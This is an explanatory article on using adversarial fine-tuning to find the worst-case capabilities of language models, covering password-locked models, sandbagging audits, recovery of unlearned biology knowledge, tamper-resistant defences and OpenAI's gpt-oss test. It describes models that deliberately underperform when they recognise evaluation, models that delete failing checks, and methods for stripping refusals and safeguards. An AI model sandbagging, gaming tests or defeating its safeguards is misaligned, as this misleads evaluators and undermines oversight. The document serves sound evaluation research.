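# Worst-case adversarial fine-tuning in AI capability evaluations

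## What does adversarial fine-tuning add to a capability evaluation?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. Developers, government institutes and outside testers run these evaluations to learn, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or work with a dangerous pathogen. They usually give the finished model questions and tasks and score its replies. In adversarial fine-tuning, an evaluator acting as an attacker first trains the model further to raise its dangerous capabilities or remove its refusals. Some real attackers can do the same, so a test without this training may underestimate what they could get the model to do.

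### Weights, training and prompts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn one text into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection in a network of simple processing nodes. When the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths to improve its performance. Nobody sets the weights by hand or can reliably tell from them what the model can do, so evaluators have to test it.

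Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. Attempts can be judged by people's preferences or by an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs.

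Refusal training uses these same methods to make a model decline requests that its developer considers harmful. It changes how the model responds to requests but may leave its knowledge mostly unchanged. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and resistance to misuse separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change stays for every later prompt. Prompting methods don't change the weights. With these, a user can reword a request, add worked examples, give the model a web browser, or ask fifty times and keep the best answer. Elicitation is evaluators' term for any method, including prompting and fine-tuning, that gets a model to show its full ability.

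### How an ordinary evaluation runs

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out what ten governments and their institutes consider a competent test. The evaluator first decides what to measure and picks a set of questions that measures it. The evaluator then sets a protocol that specifies which questions to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its answers. A program can mark multiple-choice answers. A second language model often marks open-ended answers against a rubric, and people check a sample of its marks.

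The guide suggests using a handful of questions for initial exploration, 70 to 80% of the set for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Nobody should look at that last portion until the tuning is over. The evaluator also records how much reasoning the model was allowed, how many attempts it had, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. Afterwards someone reads transcripts, especially of failures, to catch misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. All the elicitation that the guide spells out adjusts prompts, settings and scoring, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

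Even these habits are recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice announcing a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes consistent practice as only beginning to emerge.

The choice of method can affect the result more than anything else. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error). A later project, Naptime, ran the same model inside better software, without retraining it, and got 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

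### Why every test gives a lower bound

Let *S*(*w*, *e*) be the score of weights *w* under elicitation method *e*. A method is a whole procedure, such as one plain prompt, a prompt with tools and ten attempts, or a round of fine-tuning followed by prompts to the altered model. A score obtained through fine-tuning still counts towards the original *w*, because the attacker started from *w*. In the buffer-overflow case, changing *e* raised *S* from 5% to 71% while *w* stayed fixed.

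An attacker can try many methods but has limits. Let *B* be the attacker budget: the computing power, data, skill, time and access that this attacker has. Then define

*C*(*w*, *B*) = the highest *S*(*w*, *e*) over all methods *e* that cost no more than *B*.

*C* is the number that matters for misuse. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend a very similar measure. They tell developers to judge a downloadable model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do through fine-tuning, rather than by what it can do as released.

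If an evaluator tries some methods, each within the budget *B*, and reports the best score, that score is at most *C*(*w*, *B*). This is because *C* is the maximum over all methods within the budget. The two are equal only if the evaluator tried a method that achieves this maximum, and no test shows whether that happened.

Next, strike out every method that involves fine-tuning, and call the highest remaining score *C*₀(*w*, *B*). A maximum over a smaller collection cannot exceed the maximum over the larger one, so

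*C*₀(*w*, *B*) ≤ *C*(*w*, *B*).

Leaving out fine-tuning can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. A particular fine-tuning run can make a model worse, but an attacker can discard that copy and go back to the original weights, so the failed run doesn't reduce the maximum capability available to the attacker.

In practice, a measured score can exceed the true *C*. *S* is a model's average score over many runs, while a real test gives one noisy estimate of it. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, that result is partly luck and could be higher than *C*. The held-back questions in the Network's procedure guard against this. Cheating can also inflate the score, and the guide mentions models that look up the answers online or delete the checks that their code fails. Finally, if the evaluator uses more resources than the attacker has, the score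 is a lower bound for some better-resourced attacker.

With those provisos, the result is general, and researchers in the field have recognised it for some time. Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that success at a task proves a model has the capability, but failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because more training or better tools might let it succeed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about prompts alone. There are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) than particles in the known universe, so nobody can search them all, and the worst behaviour found in a search is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

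A fine-tuning test gives another lower bound on what an attacker could extract from a model, usually a better one than testing without fine-tuning gives. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds", but taken strictly, that claim is too strong, because the training can fail to bring out everything the model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some ordinary reasons for this. Supervised fine-tuning might need more examples than anyone has, or the model might do best with inhuman strategies that no human demonstration would teach it.

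The evaluator's best score is a ceiling for misuse if we assume that no attacker can elicit more from the model than the evaluator did. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think that evaluators in 2024 were far from meeting that condition. The assumption is most plausible when the evaluator can fine-tune the model and attackers cannot, and least plausible when the weights are public, because attackers then have much the same access as the evaluator.

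So the gap between *C*₀ and *C* is zero or positive, and its size has to be measured.

### Where a gap comes from

There are three reasons a model can fail a question that it would have passed after fine-tuning. It may refuse to answer. It may try to answer but mishandle the format or the tools, for example by answering in a form the grading program cannot read or by never running the code it wrote. Or it may lack the knowledge or skill.

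In an invented example, a model refuses 40 of the 100 questions on a test and gets half of the other 60 right, so it scores 30%. When an evaluator removes the refusals, the model scores 50%. When the evaluator also trains it to use its tools properly, it scores 58%.

| Invented example: what the evaluator does | Right answers out of 100 | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the questions | 30 | |
| Removes the refusals | 50 | 20 |
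| Also trains the model in tool use | 58 | 8 |

The first 20 points came from the model's willingness to answer and didn't require it to learn any subject matter. Whether they appear in a published score depends on how the evaluation counts refusals. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) finds no common protocol for this in persuasion evaluations. Scoring refusals as zero measures the model as deployed, while excluding them measures the model when it is willing to answer. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether a language model can stand in for a simulated environment, counts every missing or unusable response as a failure. There were 3,786 of these among 32,640 pairs of model and question, nearly all caused by refusals. This makes sense for *GlobeBench*, since a simulator that refuses to answer is useless. In a misuse test, the same convention gives the wrong number, at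 least if the attacker can remove the refusals.

Dropping refused questions from the count gives the right score only if they are as hard as the others. This is true in the example, where 30 correct answers out of 60 gives the right score of 50%. But questions that trigger refusals tend to be the dangerous ones, and these may be harder. If the model could answer only 10 of the 40 refused questions correctly, its score would be 40% if it refused none of them. *GlobeBench* similarly warns that success rates on answered questions aren't comparable across models, because they depend on which questions each model answered. Anti-refusal training, which makes the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse, lets the evaluator measure the true score directly.

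The gain from fine-tuning also depends on how much effort the evaluator first put into prompting. If a clever prompt had already stopped the refusals, prompting alone would have reached 50%, and fine-tuning would have added 8 points rather than 28. A large reported gain can therefore mean that the model had a lot of hidden capability, or that the prompts were poor.

The test shows only that *C* is at least 58%. The model may have given the other 42 answers wrong because it doesn't know the material or because it is reluctant to answer, and the two can be hard to tell apart. A vague answer may be a polite refusal, and Barnett and Thiergart raise the possibility that a model could underperform on purpose when it recognises a test. Further training on the subject might correct some of the 42 answers, either by bringing out what was already in the weights or by teaching the model what was missing,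 and these would support different conclusions about the model.

### Who can fine-tune

The same weights have a different *C* for each attacker, because the budget includes access. None of the methods available to someone who can only type into a chat window involve training, so the gap is zero by definition. Four groups have more access.

The most obvious actors are people who hold open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. Tse and colleagues sort them into four tiers: ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. For the largest models, they expect the need for hardware and expertise to limit serious tampering to the upper tiers. That limit protects less than it seems to, because a capable team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.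 Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of an older model, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

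Some companies keep their weights private but let customers upload examples and use a model trained on them. The same proposal cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way. The company can inspect uploads and close accounts, controls that don't exist for downloaded weights. However, Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised training data among the open technical problems.

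Someone who steals a model's weights can fine-tune it as freely as someone who downloads open weights, and the theft may go unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A safety case that assumes only the developer's own evaluators can fine-tune the model therefore also depends on how well the developer secures the weights.

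Finally, the developer has the weights, the training data, the staff and often a version of the model from before refusal training. No outsider is likely to have a larger budget for that model, so the developer is well placed to run the test on everyone else's behalf, but few developers have said that they did. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports of most leading open-weight models, and knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

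## Can fine-tuning bring out abilities that prompting misses?

Researchers don't know the true capability of an ordinary model, so they can't tell how much of it a test has missed. To get around this, they hide an ability in a model. They know how well that model can do the task, so they can measure how much of the ability each method brings out.

### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a version of this that many later studies have copied. They take a strong model and a weak one and build a training set from two kinds of example:

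- a question on its own, paired with an answer from the weak model
- a question with a password before and after it, paired with an answer from the strong model

They then fine-tune a capable model on the whole set. The resulting "password-locked" model answers like the weak model unless the password appears in the prompt. An evaluator who doesn't know the password tries to recover the hidden ability by other means.

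Let *S*(locked) be the model's score without the password, *S*(password) its score with it, and *S*(after) its score once the evaluator has tried some method. The recovered share is

*R* = [*S*(after) − *S*(locked)] / [*S*(password) − *S*(locked)].

*R* is 0 if the method finds nothing and 1 if it matches the password. A value above 1 means the method added something the password did not unlock.

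The password is itself a prompt, so in principle a long enough search over prompts would find it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability. For translating French words, "imitate a professional translator" is a reasonable prompt, but one that includes a French dictionary isn't. Their experiments therefore test whether fine-tuning can substitute for a good prompt that the evaluator hasn't found. They don't measure what a large training run could add to the model's abilities.

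The main experiments used models with about seven billion weights and four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on the three tasks with long answers, while MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a worked solution and is easier to memorise.

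Poor demonstrations limited the recovery no matter how many there were. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their own score with the password. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues think less can be concluded from Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

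The recovery also extended to questions outside the demonstrations. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics unlocked the other branches completely. In a model with both coding and mathematics locked, demonstrations of one unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent, and training on a subject outside the locked set did not unlock the locked subjects very well.

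### When there are no demonstrations

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can write a good answer but a program can mark one, because it needs only the marks. It recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and on code critiques. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever solved a problem, and it recovered nothing in another test, where the locked model produced random text.

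A little arithmetic explains the failures. Suppose the locked model gets a problem right with probability *p*. The chance of at least one right answer in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

One procedure that Greenblatt and colleagues used made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all. If *p*, the chance that an attempt is right, is one in a hundred, about 320 attempts will be right, and training can build on them. If *p* is one in a million and stays there, the chance of any right answer is about 3%. The procedure will then probably have nothing to reinforce, even if the ability is fully present in the weights.

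When reinforcement learning fails to raise a model's score, the evaluator learns little unless the model was already getting some answers right.

### Prompting and fine-tuning side by side

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they warn that the models are a poor test of prompting. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on "circuit-broken" ones, in which extra training disrupts the internal activity that leads to an unwanted answer. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples works well on locked models.

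Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) re-tested the same two types of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* and got more mixed results. They also tested four larger models that they had simply told to underperform deliberately, or "sandbag", including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two OpenAI models with published pre-release fine-tuning results. For prompting, they either showed the model five worked examples or wrote the opening words of its answer for it.

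| Model | How the researchers hid the ability | Best prompting method (%) | Best ordinary fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | Password | 57.8 | 39.2 |
| Mistral instruct | Password | 51.4 | 21.5 |
| Mistral base | Circuit breaking | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Mistral instruct | Circuit breaking | 28.1 | 34.0 |
| Mistral-24B | Instruction to underperform | 30.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction to underperform | 73.0 | 63.6 |
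| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction to underperform | 51.3 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction to underperform | 27.8 | 74.5 |

The last four rows are scores on MMLU. Prompting scored higher in four rows and fine-tuning in the other four, with some very large margins on both sides. An evaluator who used only fine-tuning on the password-locked models would have reported much too low a score, and one who used only prompting on Llama-3.3-70B would have missed more than 45 points. Since capability is the maximum over all methods, it makes sense to run both and report the better result.

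These figures probably understate what fine-tuning can do for an attacker. They are averages over five runs, and the runs varied widely. On the password-locked base model, retraining all the weights gave an average of 28% with a spread of 17 points. An attacker would keep only the model from the best run. Using too few demonstrations may also have lowered the results. Niyigaba and colleagues used as few as four in some runs and evaluated on multiple-choice benchmarks, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds.

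Niyigaba and colleagues also developed a more targeted method. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded which heads varied together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, then picked out the heads whose links weakened most. Switching those heads off, without any training, raised one prompting method's score on gpt-oss-20b from 42% to 59%. Training small adjustments to the selected heads brought both password-locked models to about 52%, with a spread of less than two points between runs.

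Ordinary fine-tuning had averaged 39% and 21% on the same two models, so it missed a large part of the ability that changing the weights could bring out.

### When the evaluator doesn't know what is hidden

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested evaluators who did not know. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A "red team" prepared five models, and a "blue team" had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

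Two of the five models had hidden abilities. Cedar, a version of Llama with 70 billion weights, imitated a version with 8 billion on most tasks. Oak did the same only on capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the red team had made them confusing. One overused double negatives, and another occasionally switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. The third, Yew, was an ordinary 8-billion-weight Llama padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a bigger model performing badly.

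The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It was suspicious of all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Much of the error came from prompting. Some prompts unrelated to the task raised the scores of honest models as much as those of models that were hiding something, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

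In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune. It trained models on a single question from the test, with a correct answer written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked, and the team now identified it correctly. The team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking puzzles. After the game, the researchers found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 35 percentage points. The team's final tally was still only two out of five.

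Training also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding abilities. The model with the double negatives gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and the blue team continued to believe it was underperforming there. The plain 8-billion-weight Llama, the team's trusted reference, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Part of these gains could be luck, because the team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation.

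On tic-tac-toe, most of the models rose to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration, which is closer to copying an answer than to revealing a skill. Oak's result is also hard to interpret. The password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, so a gain of 35 points gives an *R* of about 2.7. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than undoing the lock.

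How much these false positives matter depends on the purpose of the test. Someone investigating whether a model is deceiving its evaluators needs to separate hidden ability from ordinary improvement, which fine-tuning did poorly. The distinction mostly doesn't matter when estimating what an attacker could get out of the model, because the attacker benefits either way. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that, for now, developers use training to remove any underperformance instead of relying on detecting it.

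The type of training mattered a great deal. The blue team's anti-refusal training cut refusals almost to zero, but no model's performance improved, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities this way, but Taylor and colleagues point out that those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

Training on a different task helped only where the underperformance was broad. When the researchers trained Cedar on a science question, its score on the hacking puzzles rose by 17 points. Oak underperformed on only one ability, and training it on other tasks improved that ability almost not at all. This is less encouraging than the wide transfer Greenblatt and colleagues saw. If an evaluator has no correct demonstrations of the dangerous task, training on safer substitutes could fail to bring out a narrowly hidden ability.

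### Undoing unlearning

Passwords are an artificial way to hide an ability, but developers might actually use unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, before releasing a model. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and then tried to recover the knowledge.

They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Guessing gives a score of about 0.25. Five of their attacks changed only the model's input. The other six tampered with the model itself: two altered its internal activity as it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The table gives the best version of each unlearned model. The last column is the MT-Bench score, which indicates how well the model still writes and answers ordinary questions.

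| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
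| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Before any attack, every unlearning method brings the score close to guessing. Input attacks raise the scores only a little. The best one takes RR from 0.26 to 0.28, recovering about 5% of the 0.44 that RR had removed, and an evaluator who stopped there could reasonably conclude that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack takes RR to 0.66, recovering about 91%. With ELM, tampering recovers everything that unlearning had removed.

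Che and colleagues also gave each method an overall score for how well it removes the target knowledge while sparing everything else. Let *B* be the WMDP-Bio score and *G* a weighted average of three tests of general ability. For an original model *M* and its unlearned version *M*′,

*U* = {[*B*(*M*) − *B*(*M*′)] − [*G*(*M*) − *G*(*M*′)]} / [*B*(*M*) − *B*(guessing)].

A perfect method scores 1. ELM lowered *B* by 0.46 and *G* by only about 0.03, so its score is (0.46 − 0.03) / 0.45, or roughly 0.95. Yet tampering brought the same model back to the original's level. The formula doesn't measure what happens after an attack, so a method can score nearly 1 even if the knowledge is very easy to restore.

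Restoring the lost ability took little training. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 weight updates or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods, a single update raised performance by more than 25 percentage points. TAR was the only method that largely withstood fine-tuning, but it left its models with little general ability. They scored 0.12 on MT-Bench and often struggled to produce fluent text.

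Some of the attacks trained the model on biology papers, which could have taught it something new, so these results don't prove that the knowledge was in the weights all along. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in fine-tuning studies without a password, it isn't always clear whether training has revealed an ability or taught it again. Here, most of the gain more likely came from knowledge the model still had, because a model that had really lost the subject would be unlikely to relearn most of the material on a broad biology exam from at most 128 short extracts. The distinction doesn't matter for misuse, since an attacker could do the same training.

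### Fine-tuning as a safety margin for prompts

Che and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can inform estimates of the risk from users of a closed model, even though most of them can only send it prompts. Evaluators can't test prompt attacks that haven't been invented yet. Fine-tuning could serve as a harsher test, much as engineers test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. If unforeseen prompts rarely achieve more than fine-tuning does, the fine-tuned score is a cautious estimate of what those prompts might achieve.

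To check this, the researchers saved eight snapshots of each unlearning run and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65 models. They compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

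The evidence is good for this set of models, but it is narrower than the counts suggest. All 65 are derived from one small model, and many are snapshots of the same training run, so they aren't independent trials. The rule also fails for the original model, where the best input attack reached 0.75 and the best tampering attack only 0.71. That model had no suppressed knowledge to recover, and better prompting helped more. Fine-tuning may be a cautious guide to what prompt attacks can achieve mainly when a developer has tried to suppress something.

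Tampering can also help to forecast how vulnerable a model is to input attacks. Gentler tampering attacks, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, were more useful for this because their success correlated with that of input attacks. When the researchers predicted each model's worst result under input attacks, adding tampering results to input results raised the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. Harmful fine-tuning attacks are better suited to setting a cautious upper bound.

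Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine models, including eight that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompting, but nine models are too few to establish a correlation.

### Defences that are meant to survive fine-tuning

Some safeguards are meant to make a model resist further training, including TAR and RepNoise, two of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. The designers of such a safeguard usually evaluate it by fine-tuning the protected model on harmful examples and checking whether it still refuses.

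Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that a defence that held up in its designers' own tests could fail when someone shuffled the training data differently, used other training software or changed the format of the prompts. An attacker could change any of these incidental details, so the original test results can be misleading.

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys 15 defences, ten of them published since 2025. The researchers reason that an attacker wants a model that gives harmful answers and is still competent, so a defence can work by preventing either. Twelve of the defences use what they call anchoring, which shapes the model so that training on harmful examples makes little progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the training succeed but causes it to wreck the model's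 ordinary abilities.

The researchers tested six of the defences on four open-weight models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models. Each attack trained the model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. An automatic judge scored, from 0 to 1, how useful the models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests were. The researchers measured competence with a separate set of 600 ordinary questions.

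All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.37, and individual rises ranged from 0.02 to 0.52. On Llama-3.1 with the fastest learning setting, the defences were making almost no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

With a defence called VAA, the harmfulness score of one model, Zephyr, never went above 0.07. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr answered only 43% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 66% for the undefended one. With the same defence on another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose to 0.36 before falling back to 0.24, while competence dropped from 46% to 26%. An attacker would have ended up with a more compliant but much less capable model. Reporting only the harmfulness score would make that attack look more successful than it was.

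Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to designers having to build each defence against an assumed, limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short burst of training. A real attacker can go past that limit. The researchers conclude that, in most cases, current defences delay the attack rather than prevent it.

They have also claimed that a single attack designed with the defences in mind defeats every defence they evaluated. The 72 runs don't test that stronger claim, because they only prolong one ordinary attack. They also cover only six of the 15 defences, with one run per combination. VAA's result on Zephyr may or may not survive a longer attack. The experiments also mainly measure the models' willingness to answer, since the judge scores answers to requests that the released models usually refuse. All six defences leave most of the underlying knowledge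 in the weights, whereas filtering the pre-training data is meant to keep it out.

### From planted abilities to frontier models

A method's failure in these experiments is better evidence about how it would work on the most advanced models than its success is. If a method can't bring out an ability hidden behind a simple password, there is little reason to trust it with an ability hidden in a subtler way. This applies to anti-refusal training on its own, to reinforcement learning that starts from very poor performance, and to any single round of prompting. A method that succeeds may have done so only because the password lock was easy to break.

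Most of the locked models acquired their ability first and learned to hide it later, through a fairly light round of fine-tuning, and there is some evidence that this made them easier to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to hide an ability from the start, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. They all still unlocked with a small number of demonstrations, but nobody has run the same comparison on a large model.

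The experimenters also had the advantage of good demonstrations. GPT-4 supplied the coding and mathematics answers for models with seven billion weights, and Claude Opus supplied the demonstrations for the auditing game. The developer of a frontier model may have no stronger model to use, and on some tasks no human expert who does better. The experiment with Llama 7B's answers suggests that training would then recover only part of the ability, and that adding more examples of the same quality would not recover the rest. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a reliable way to mark the answers, which is easy to find for a hacking puzzle but hard to find for an open-ended research project.

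The planted locks also don't react to what the evaluator does. Taylor and colleagues consider a model that underperforms for its own reasons. It might perform well when it recognises training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might never make a good attempt, leaving nothing to reinforce. Its abilities would be harder to elicit than Cedar's or Oak's. It could also be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about when to underperform, and an evaluator could read that reasoning. Cedar's transcripts did not reveal its policy, which had been trained into it.

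Finally, the experimenters decided how much ability to hide when they chose the weak model for the strong one to imitate, and a different choice would have produced a different gap. A recovery of 40 points is therefore evidence about the method, but not about how much an ordinary evaluation underestimates a model that nobody has locked. The unlearning results are more relevant to that question because they test methods a developer might apply, but they cover only one eight-billion-parameter model. Finding out how much the tests of a particular frontier model have missed requires fine-tuning that model.

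## How much did fine-tuning add in a real pre-release test?

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), which reports a pre-release test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight gpt-oss models. The researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), then compared it with human experts and other models. Other developers of open-weight models had estimated possible harms by counting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are a poor guide to what a copy can do after an attacker retrains it.

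OpenAI wanted to know whether MFT could bring the model to "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking severe risks. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, which the framework also covers, because the model was far from High there and they doubted that more fine-tuning would change this.

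### The assumed attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong training skills, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so few outsiders could have matched their technique.

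The assumed attacker's seven-figure budget is large compared with the cost of training the model itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which an attacker at the upper end of the budget could have paid. This attacker mainly lacks the expertise, the data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run. OpenAI left estimates of the cost of an attack for later, so the budget describes the assumed attacker and not necessarily what the researchers spent.

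The training had two stages. In the first, anti-refusal training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model did as well as before on GPQA's science questions.

The second stage trained the model in one subject, with tools. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser while answering public, in-house and synthetic questions. For cybersecurity, it had a browser and a command-line terminal and practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

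The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss still scored below o3 after MFT, it was presumably below High too. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. They also tested three competing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would give attackers capabilities they didn't already have.

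### Biology

The researchers used four main biology tests. The long-form questions are about the stages of creating a biological threat. The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn only by working in the field. In the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model is given a laboratory procedure containing an error and must identify what went wrong. The table combines the researchers' results with expert scores from OpenAI's model card.

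| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after MFT, against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (most common expert answers) | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
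| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released model scored 0 on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After MFT, it exceeded the expert score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser, and only part of it to greater biological ability.

The jump from 0 overstates what fine-tuning added. The rival models also refused some of these questions, but the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, and sampled repeatedly until a model answered. The rivals then scored about as well as gpt-oss did after MFT. The score of 0 for gpt-oss was measured without either method. If jailbreaks would also have worked on gpt-oss, its best score without fine-tuning, *C*₀, was well above 0, and good prompting could have produced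 much of the same gain.

Protocol debugging was harder to improve. The model fell furthest short of experts here in early experiments, so the researchers built extra training data for it, but the model still didn't reach the expert score on either test. TroubleshootingBench is the better check of the two because scientists wrote it from procedures used in their own labs and not available online, so the model couldn't get the answers directly from a browser or from memorized protocols.

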